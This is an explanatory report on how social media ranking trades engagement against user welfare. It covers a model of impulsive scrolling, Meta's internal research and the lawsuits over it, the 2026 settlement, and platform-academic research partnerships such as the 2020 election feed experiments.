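The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and six weeks may be too short to show a recovery, since YouTube's watch time took up to three months to recover. The overall fall in engagement is also significant only at the 10% level under a stricter statistical method. Still, the study suggests that removing toxic posts doesn't always pay for itself quickly.

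How much use a platform loses by making its feed safer depends partly on the method. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranking with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform. Exposure to toxic content fell by 27%, but use of the platform fell by 35%. Random selection also stops favoring the other content users like, so this is a poor estimate of the loss from reducing toxic content alone. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, researchers cut exposure to toxic content with a redesigned feed that people still enjoyed, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

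### Why longer sessions can leave users worse off

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey of 4,120 people to test whether people use a cleaner feed less because they liked the old one better. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than similar neutral ones, which suggests that they clicked on posts they would rather have avoided. Posts that were merely profane had no such effect.

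*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets some value from each post until it has had enough. But it can leave only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self. Four quantities determine what happens:

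- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self.
- W is the value of doing something else for as long as a post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self.

The first part of a visit lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second part, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the two parts gives

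average length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and both figures are zero.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its posts harder to resist without making them any better.

| p | Posts per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
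| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.833 (five in six) | 15 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Visits get 50% longer while their value to the user falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if the platform can change only p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero net value. If p rises any further, the user quits and engagement drops abruptly from its peak.

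The platform could also have reached 15 posts per visit by holding p at 0 and keeping the reflective self interested for longer, with q at about 0.933. The net value would then be 7.5. Session length is 15 in both cases, so a company that looks only at session length cannot tell them apart, even if it cares only about its users' happiness.

Retention is a better guide, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to come back. But it comes back even if the visit is worth only slightly more than nothing, so high retention does not mean that users get much from the app.

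The model leaves out a lot, including the way a habit can change what someone wants later, and it assumes that users can judge in advance what a visit will be worth. In the model, engagement and welfare can rise together up to a point if more tempting posts are also more valuable. To find that point, the company needs evidence besides behaviour, such as asking people whether they were glad they stayed.

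### What pushes companies towards safety

Retention gives a company reason to deal with harms that drive users away, such as spam or bullying. It gives much less reason to deal with harms from things users enjoy, or harms to people who never open the app. Other pressures give companies reason to address some of these harms.

Advertisers don't want their ads next to hate speech, and many raised concerns after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The average price of a thousand ad views on the platform fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as anecdotal evidence that advertisers may not respond much to toxicity. Even advertisers who do avoid toxic content have little reason to object if a fourteen-year-old stays up until two in the morning watching harmless videos.

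Laws and lawsuits can make a company pay for that kind of harm. In the trial where Béjar testified, American states are seeking about $200 billion from Meta. A sum like that, or a large DSA fine, could cost the company more than a small loss of sessions. But legal penalties apply only to harms that legislators have named and somebody can prove, and they can be slow to arrive.

According to Senator Schatz's office, a court filing in the American litigation alleges that in 2019 Meta considered making all teenagers' accounts private and decided against it after finding that this would "likely smash engagement". The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) says the filing also cites an estimate by Meta's growth team that the company would lose 1.5 million teenage users if it made the change. Meta began making teenagers' accounts private by default in September 2024. It told Scripps News that the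 allegations rely on "cherry-picked quotes".

Meta says 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions on its teen accounts. This suggests that a protective default can last once a company has decided to bear the cost. It doesn't show that 97% are happy with the restrictions, because users of that age need a parent's permission to loosen them. Lawsuits may discourage a company from studying harm, since its findings can become evidence against it.

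Employees can object to harms that nobody outside has noticed. In 2020 more than 1,500 Facebook workers joined an internal group to protest the company's decisions. After that year's election, a team persuaded Zuckerberg to give more weight to the quality of news publishers. Some staff wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make it permanent. Executives make the final decision, and employees may overlook problems in countries and languages they don't know.

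Bad publicity helped push Facebook towards its 2021 changes to political content. But such pressure depends on what journalists and researchers can document, so harm that shows up only in a company's own logs is unlikely to damage its reputation.

### Cuts to moderation in 2025 and 2026

Recent job cuts suggest that these pressures have not protected safety staff. TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in both 2025 and 2026 (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds of workers as platforms turn to AI. In Britain, dismissed TikTok moderators are contesting the cuts (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

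Meta is making a similar shift. In March 2026 it announced plans to rely less on outside moderation firms, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Language models had already taken over about half of all human review requests, and Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten requests for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

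Using fewer moderators does not necessarily make a platform less safe. Meta says that in its tests, its new AI systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Meta disputes that it is making the change to save money, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the company expects to save billions a year.

Employees are less positive. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that the AI struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be accurate, since Meta's figures are averages and could look good even if results in less common languages are poor.

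Moderators mainly decide what stays on a platform, so these cuts are weak evidence of how companies now rank what remains. Meta's internal reviews of new products are more relevant to ranking. The American public radio station WYSU (2025) reported in May that Meta planned to automate many of the risk assessments in those reviews, partly to move faster against competitors such as TikTok and OpenAI. If software approves more changes, fewer employees will be able to object before a launch.

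## What happens when a company's own research finds harm?

To fix a harmful feed, a company has to find out what is wrong with it, and someone usually has to write the findings down. Suppose a researcher at a platform writes a memo reporting that the feed shows more diet videos to girls who dislike their bodies than to other girls. Engineers can use the memo to change the ranking. But an employee can also leak it, and anyone who sues the company may obtain it through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In court, the memo would help prove that the company knew about the problem and when it found out.

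The damage from the memo depends on what the company did next. If engineers fixed the ranking within a month, the company's lawyers might want to show the memo to a jury, but if managers left the ranking alone because the fix would reduce engagement, the company could lose the case because of it. The legal risk is therefore greatest for research into harms that a company doesn't expect to fix. Avoiding the research is risky too, since problems can grow unnoticed and a court may decide that the company should have known about them.

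Most of the public evidence on how companies respond when their own research finds harm concerns Meta, and its strength varies. Plaintiffs' allegations are untested, even when they quote real documents. Witnesses under oath face penalties for lying, but they may have seen only a small part of the company's work. Internal documents record what staff wrote at the time, often without the data behind it. Court findings carry the most legal weight, but the court may have decided a narrower question than the one the public is asking.

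### The emotional contagion study

In 2014 Adam Kramer, a researcher at Facebook, and the academics Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks*, a study of whether moods spread through a feed. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had run an A/B test on 689,003 users. It left some posts with positive words out of one group's feeds and some posts with negative words out of another's. For the control groups, it left out posts at random.

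People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own posts. The opposite happened when Facebook hid negative posts. The effects were tiny, at most about one word in a thousand, and counting words does not measure how people felt.

Publication caused an outcry because users had not known they were in an experiment. Kramer and colleagues had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook ran it. The journal's editor published a note of concern about consent, Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused, and Facebook later announced stricter internal review of research on sensitive subjects.

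The critics had a point, since someone with depression could have spent a week with a gloomier feed without knowing why. But Facebook changed people's feeds all the time to test new versions of its product. If it had run the same test and published nothing, hardly anyone would have complained. Other companies could easily have concluded that publishing an experiment was riskier than running one.

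### Frances Haugen's disclosures

Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to American authorities and The Wall Street Journal. On 14 September 2021 the newspaper reported an internal finding that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Haugen testified before the Senate three weeks later.

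Facebook replied that the research covered twelve issues, including loneliness and anxiety, and that for every issue except body image, more of the girls struggling with it said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It also said the research could not establish cause and effect. That is a fair criticism of a survey in which teenagers explain their own feelings, but Facebook was better placed than anyone to run experiments that could have shown whether Instagram caused the harm.

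Some of the leaked documents were about recommendations. NBC News reported in October 2021 that a Facebook researcher had created an account in 2019 for "Carol Smith", an invented conservative mother in North Carolina. Within two days, Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory, to the account. One test account cannot show how often this happened to real people, but it gave engineers a specific fault to investigate.

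### Zuckerberg's 2021 email

The day after the Journal's article appeared, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives that he was considering whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email through discovery, and it became public in early 2026, according to The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* (2026).

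Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study such harms, and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought that Meta attracted criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made its platforms look worse than others. He believed Meta deserved praise for studying social problems, but that the media were more likely to use the research against it. He also suggested that leaks might be part of the reason the rest of the industry did less.

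At least two executives argued for continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to areas where a problem clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. That would save effort but make new problems harder to find, because somebody has to study a problem before a correlation can appear. David Ginsberg, another vice president, said the research helped Meta build a good product regardless of any wider social goals.

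A few days later Guy Rosen, who led integrity work, set out options ranging from centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, so that Meta could control who saw their work, to disbanding them and hiring outside firms when it needed research. The executives recommended centralising. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was about to testify before Congress and warned that announcing the change after his testimony would make it look as though he had been hiding something. Meta announced it before he testified.

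The headline of 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* goes further than the email, in which Zuckerberg raised a question but did not order anyone to stop. Meta says it is proud of its research and has used the results to make improvements such as teen accounts. Still, the email is good evidence that Zuckerberg saw research as a source of risk and believed that rivals benefited from doing less of it. Centralising the work also had a drawback, because a report that fewer people can read is less likely to leak but also less likely to reach an engineer who could fix the problem.

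### What Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage told the Senate

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers testified to a Senate committee that the company's lawyers had blocked, narrowed and edited studies of harm. Both had worked on virtual reality headsets. They were among six current and former employees who gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

The two researchers gave more detail in written answers to senators. Sattizahn says in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* that lawyers ruled out whole studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta, and that they stopped him from analysing data in ways that might make the products look harmful. He says that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers reviewed nearly every report he published at Meta and edited the results.

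*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* describes similar restrictions. Savage was the only researcher on Meta's VR team who specialised in young people, but she says lawyers would not let her investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. She turned instead to public app reviews, where users described some of those harms, but anyone outside Meta could have collected the same evidence.

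One dispute concerns an interview in Germany in which a mother and her elder son talked about a younger boy's use of a headset. The whistleblowers say Meta erased what the family told them about sexual harm to children. Meta neither confirmed nor denied this, but said privacy law requires companies to delete information from children under 13 if a parent has not given verifiable consent. Sattizahn and Savage reply that nobody interviewed the younger boy or recorded anything that identified him, and that his mother had consented.

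Meta rejects the wider accusation, saying it rests on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It says that lawyers offer advice but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies go ahead. It also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022.

That figure doesn't rebut the whistleblowers' complaint, which is about which questions they could ask and what they could report. They don't claim that Meta stopped all such research, and Sattizahn says they carried out many of the studies themselves. Savage adds that an approved study may never take place. Meta approved her Project Horton, on ways of establishing users' ages, but did not carry it out. The company says it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage says the parental controls came out before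 Meta approved the project, so they could not explain why it changed its mind.

Their first-hand evidence comes mostly from VR, which is very different from a ranked feed. Savage says that researchers on Instagram and other products told her of similar interference, but that evidence is second-hand. Sattizahn describes one exchange about ranking. He says that when he raised the concern that Instagram posts might cause new problems in VR, the leadership replied that the VR feed would use the same ranking as Instagram. He knew of no work to check whether that was safe.

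The lawyers' involvement also matters because American law generally lets a client keep legal advice secret, even in discovery. Zuckerberg had headed his email "privileged and confidential", but it became public anyway. In October 2025 Yvonne Williams, a judge in the District of Columbia, ruled that this protection did not cover several messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings, because of an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted findings. Williams was deciding which documents Meta had to hand over, not whether it had committed fraud, but a judge's assessment supports the researchers' account more strongly than another accusation would. *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears* (Yuan, 2026) reports that a former Meta researcher made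 similar claims to a jury in August 2026.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study, which Meta called Project Mercury, of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week away, people reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. These results come from internal documents that American school districts quoted in a court filing, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

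The districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. At least one employee disagreed, writing that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared keeping quiet about the results to the tobacco industry's conduct, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*. Neither message shows why managers stopped the project.

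Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company was disappointed because the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reported. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better after leaving because they expect to. This is a weakness because participants know whether they have left Facebook, so the study can't use an equivalent of the dummy pill given to control groups in drug trials.

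Participants' knowledge of what they had given up is also a reason to do more research. Meta could have asked people beforehand what they expected, or changed the feeds of people who stayed without telling them. If the allegation is right, the company justified stopping by citing a fault it might have reduced. The result was not very surprising. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) had reported small improvements in well-being among Americans paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those participants also knew what they had given up, so that study has the same weakness.

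The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of misleading Congress by saying it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*. Mercury alone doesn't prove that Meta misled Congress, because a study of leaving Facebook may reveal little about girls on Instagram. Like other studies of leaving a platform, it also cannot isolate the effect of the ranking.

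### The 2026 trials

Several cases against social media companies reached trial in 2026. The table gives the results reported in The Straits Times' *Meta reaches $21.2b settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) and ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

| Case | Result | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta | A jury set a penalty of $375 million in March. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and add safety measures | Meta misled consumers about safety and created a public nuisance |
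| Kaley G.M. v. Meta and Google, in Los Angeles | A jury awarded $6 million in March | The companies were liable for her depression and anxiety |
| Tennessee v. Meta | Meta settled in August, during the trial | Nothing |
| Four states v. Meta, in Oakland | Meta settled in August, in the trial's second week | Nothing |

Meta also settled with a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, but claims from about 1,200 other districts remained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that a judge in Los Angeles had refused to overturn the verdict there. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and has said it will appeal in New Mexico too.

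Internal research matters most when the claim is deception, as it was in New Mexico, because a jury can then compare what a company told the public with what its staff had found. The state argued that publishing the harms would have corrected Meta's misleading statements about safety. A company could respond to that verdict by publishing more of its research, by doing less research, or by saying less in public about how safe its products are.

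In a deposition shown to the New Mexico jury, Zuckerberg was asked about cosmetic filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. He said he had not found the anecdotal examples convincing as clear evidence of harm, according to Fortune (2026). It is reasonable to want good evidence before restricting what people can do with their own pictures, but Zuckerberg's company also controls most of the research that could provide it.

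The verdicts do not settle the scientific argument over social media and mental health. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts keep rejecting the verdicts' premise. The Los Angeles jury decided one person's case, so its verdict is a poor guide to the average effect on millions of teenagers.

The trials have also revealed less about ranking than the headlines suggest. Section 230, an American law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Techdirt says the plaintiffs' lawyers avoided this protection by presenting decisions about other people's posts as defects in the product's design. This encourages lawyers to focus on features such as notifications and endless scrolling. A jury that hears about all of them together does not have to determine how much harm the ranking objective caused.

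### The Meta settlement

The Oakland trial, at which Béjar testified, ended on 26 August 2026. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that $12 billion of this is guaranteed and that most of the rest depends on rivals accepting similar restrictions and payments. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

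Under the settlement with Meta, teenagers will by default be limited to two hours a day and blocked between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these restrictions (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The main change to ranking is an optional feed that is not personalised. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this a missed opportunity in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). The new feed is off by default, covers only the home feed, and uses a chronological order, which users tend to dislike. She would have preferred to let users choose the topics and people they wanted to see. Teenagers who keep the default settings will spend less time with Meta's ranking, but Meta can leave the ranking itself much as it was.

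The settlement creates a new form of inside access by letting an independent auditor examine raw data, internal documents and communications, and question staff. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor's job is to check whether Meta is keeping to the agreement, which is narrower than studying how its feeds affect people.

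The auditor also cannot see privileged material, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). If lawyers are as closely involved in sensitive research as Sattizahn and Savage say, that exclusion could cover some of the most useful documents. Summaries of the findings will be public, but Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

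Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* reports that Meta says the settlement will also set up an independent research foundation, and that Meta will share data from consenting users with it. The data could be valuable, particularly if it includes records of what teenagers saw. But people who consent may differ from those who don't, and donated records cannot replace experiments on the ranking.

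### Court disclosure as a source of evidence

According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the states relied heavily on research and messages obtained from Meta through discovery. A voluntary data programme would not have released Zuckerberg's email, and researchers who ask a platform for data rarely see what its executives said about it.

Plaintiffs' lawyers look for documents that will help them win. A study that found no harm, or a record of managers approving an expensive fix, is of little use to them. The company can submit such documents itself, though doing so may invite questions about others. Readers of the court record therefore see documents chosen by two sets of lawyers, neither of whom is trying to give a balanced account of the research.

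Disclosure can also stop suddenly when a case settles. Zuckerberg was likely to testify in Oakland until the settlement ended the trial. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, told Jackson she would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew. The states presumably weighed a fuller public record against $12 billion and immediate changes for teenagers, which would be hard to turn down.

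Documents disclosed in an October 2026 court filing show that Meta had set an internal goal to get academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to declining mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. The documents also describe Meta rebuffing employees' efforts to study its effect on teenagers' health. Many researchers dispute Haidt's conclusions for their own reasons, so the goal does not show that his academic critics were acting for Meta.

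### TikTok, YouTube and Snap

Much less evidence has emerged about Meta's rivals. The most revealing documents about TikTok became public by accident in October 2024, when Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint with faulty redactions. NPR reported that TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers to limit their time in the app, and that their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

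The complaint also alleged that TikTok had changed its recommender system after an internal report found too many "not attractive" people in the main feed. This claim is more directly about ranking than most of those against Meta. TikTok accused NPR of publishing sealed material and said the complaint used misleading quotations from outdated documents. Without the full report, outsiders cannot tell how large the change was or how long it lasted.

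In his 2021 email, Zuckerberg claimed that YouTube "seems to intentionally bury its head in the sand" and guessed that Snap and Twitter might lack the resources for such research. He is not a reliable source on this, because he runs a competing company and had a grievance. The Verge points out that YouTube has a committee of outside experts on young people and that Snap has published a digital well-being index since 2022, but neither shows whether the companies test their own ranking for harm.

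Google describes YouTube as a streaming platform that people watch mainly on television, not a social network like its rivals, according to LegalReader. The Los Angeles jury nevertheless found Google liable alongside Meta. TikTok and Snap had settled with Kaley G.M. before the trial, so the jury did not have to decide whether they were liable.

The lack of documents may mean that these companies found less harm, looked for it less or kept their findings better hidden. Meta's record may look worse partly because it employed so many people to study its products, and because one of them made copies of their work. *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms* (Euronews, 2026) covers a trial of the two companies that began in late October 2026 and could reveal more about Snap.

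## How independent is research done with a platform's help?

The emotional contagion study had three authors, two of them academics who could not have run the experiment without Facebook. Joint projects let outsiders use data and run experiments that they otherwise could not. They also give the company some control over the research question, the data, the analysis, the funding or the decision to publish.

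*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) described the usual position as a standoff, because companies are unwilling to give the same person full access and full freedom to publish. Their employees and consultants can see what they need but must get permission to publish, while outside academics can publish freely but see very little.

### Social Science One

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford proposed giving one group of academics inside access to Facebook and another the freedom to publish. Senior scholars in the first group would sign confidentiality agreements, examine Facebook's data and systems, and give up the right to publish from them without approval. They would work out which questions the data could answer, then choose the second group through an open competition. Those academics would receive a suitable dataset and could publish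 without Facebook's approval. Eight foundations with different political outlooks would provide the money.

King and Persily set up Social Science One to run the scheme, with Facebook as its first partner. They developed the plan days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018. The senior scholars had to tell the public if Facebook withheld something they needed.

Social Science One's first dataset was meant to cover links that people had shared on Facebook, but by August 2019 the 83 scholars who had won funding had only part of it. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019) reported that the foundations funding the project wanted to wind it down unless Facebook delivered the rest by 30 September, though they accepted that the legal and technical problems were harder than anyone had expected. In December, Social Science One's co-chairs and European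 advisers called the situation "untenable" and said the data Facebook had released so far had extremely limited scientific value.

The design covered funding and publication but left Facebook in control of the data. The academics complained in public, but they had no way to make the company provide the data.

In 2020 Facebook released a fuller dataset that gave the number of views, clicks and shares for each link, broken down by users' country, age, gender and political leaning. In September 2021 The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* revealed that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not detect. Feinberg reported in The Independent that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had discovered the error. By then researchers had been using Facebook's data for about two years.

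Allen and colleagues (2022) repeated one of their own studies with corrected data. Fake news made up 10% of clicks on links in December 2018 in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. But in a representative panel run by the research firm Nielsen, the figure was only 2.5%. Most of the remaining gap came from a rule Facebook had applied deliberately, which excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares. People who see fake news are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other news, so the rule inflated fake news's percentage of clicks. The rule was documented, but it distorted the results more than the error did.

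Researchers still use the dataset. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) uses it to study how Facebook amplified 130,448 links between 2017 and 2022.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies

For the 2020 US election, Facebook (later renamed Meta) let academics change people's feeds. Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, and Talia Stroud, who studies communication at the University of Texas at Austin, led the outside team, whose members already had links to Social Science One. The team planned 17 papers with Meta's researchers. University College Dublin notes that Meta supplied 12 co-authors for the paper on chronological feeds alone.

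The two projects divided control differently.

| | Social Science One | 2020 election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Academics chose it, within a topic agreed with Facebook | Academics and Meta staff designed the studies, but Meta would not try newly invented changes to the feed |
| Data | Facebook prepared a dataset and handed it over | Meta kept the raw data on individual users |
| Analysis | Academics did it themselves | Academics had the final say and worked on the code with Meta staff |
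| Money | Foundations paid | Meta paid for the research, but the academics took nothing for themselves |
| Publication | Facebook had no right of approval | Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds but could not block a result |

The team also preregistered its analyses, publicly filing its hypotheses and methods before the data were available. This made it hard for either side to drop an inconvenient measure later or search for a flattering one.

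Three experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Facebook and Instagram recruited adults through in-app invitations, and those who agreed answered surveys before and after the election. Each of the Facebook experiments had about 23,000 participants.

The first experiment, which also included about 21,000 people on Instagram, was the test of chronological feeds that cut time spent on the platforms and increased the share of views going to untrustworthy sources. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, also found that people with the chronological feed saw more political content. On Facebook, they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed had no significant effect on how much people knew about politics, how far apart their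 views were on political issues, or how strongly they disliked the other party (affective polarisation).

The second experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less. Their political attitudes did not measurably change, but they knew less about the news. Slowing the spread of reshares therefore has a drawback, because resharing spreads true stories as well as false ones.

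In the third experiment, Facebook lowered the ranking of content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that these sources' share of views fell from 53.7% to 36.2% among 23,377 participants. Again, none of eight preregistered measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The share of views going to sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation fell by more than a quarter, from 0.76% to 0.55%, while time spent on Facebook did not change significantly. Facebook judges changes by sessions and time spent, so it would lose fairly little by making this improvement.

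A fourth paper used combined figures for all adult American users and found that many political news links reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals. Messing, a researcher at New York University, objected in Science that figures for whole links could not support the paper's claims about how the ranking algorithm contributed to this split. The paper's authors disagreed. Other academics can apply to check much of the project's work using de-identified data held by the University of Michigan, but they have to start from the data Meta supplied.

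### "Independence by permission"

The project had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings, read its emails and drafts, and conducted 41 interviews with its members. In *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission from Meta". He explained why in a Tech Policy Press interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

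The academics did not always know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. In one case, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After Science had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data, because another team on the project had a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. He found Meta's staff keen to help with methods.

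He also had doubts about the order of the papers. Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects, and recommended finishing them first. The first headlines about the project then suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The recommendation could have been innocent, because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data, and leading journals like them. The academics also agreed to the order. But a company can gain a good deal if the results it expects to look better are published first, even if it doesn't change any of the papers.

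Meta also controlled its own publicity. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause, and Science also objected to Clegg's interpretation. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out but waited after Stroud and Tucker protested.

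The academics avoided an obvious conflict of interest by refusing Meta's money, but Wagner pointed out that researchers in many countries could not afford to do the same. They would have to find their own money for assistants and, in this case, a public relations firm.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's ranking

The experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's normal ranking, which Facebook changed while the experiment was running. Around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the published study had not mentioned these measures.

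To estimate the effect, they used the links dataset that Facebook built for Social Science One. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The experiment had found that content from such sources was 40.9% less common in the normal feed than in the chronological one.

If 10% of views in the chronological feed went to untrustworthy sources, the share in the normal feed would be 5.9%. If the emergency measures had cut that share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been 7.8% without them, and the gap between the feeds would shrink from 41% to 22%. This calculation is rough, because the drop began almost halfway through the experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also say that a surge of election misinformation may have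 affected their estimate. But on these figures, the normal ranking would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, which answers part of the objection. The study still assigned feeds at random, so the comparison is valid for the ranking Facebook was using at the time. But readers could not tell from the paper's general warning that the company changed the ranking partway through, or that it did so to reduce one of the things the study measured.

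The argument continued in an exchange with two of the project's academics, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It also argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate. The 2020 team used such classifiers, for instance to decide who was liberal and who was conservative.

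Preregistration does not protect against this problem, because it binds only the researchers. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows it is being studied could change its ranking to look better. They do not accuse Meta of doing so, and the company had an obvious reason to act against false claims of voter fraud that autumn. They want platforms to disclose major ranking changes consistently so that researchers can check for themselves.

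### Small effects and long-term change

Stroud and Tucker said in a joint statement that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same, according to UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election* (2023). Three months might have been too short, or people might have used the platforms for so long that a new feed made little difference. Users also get political information from television, friends and elsewhere.

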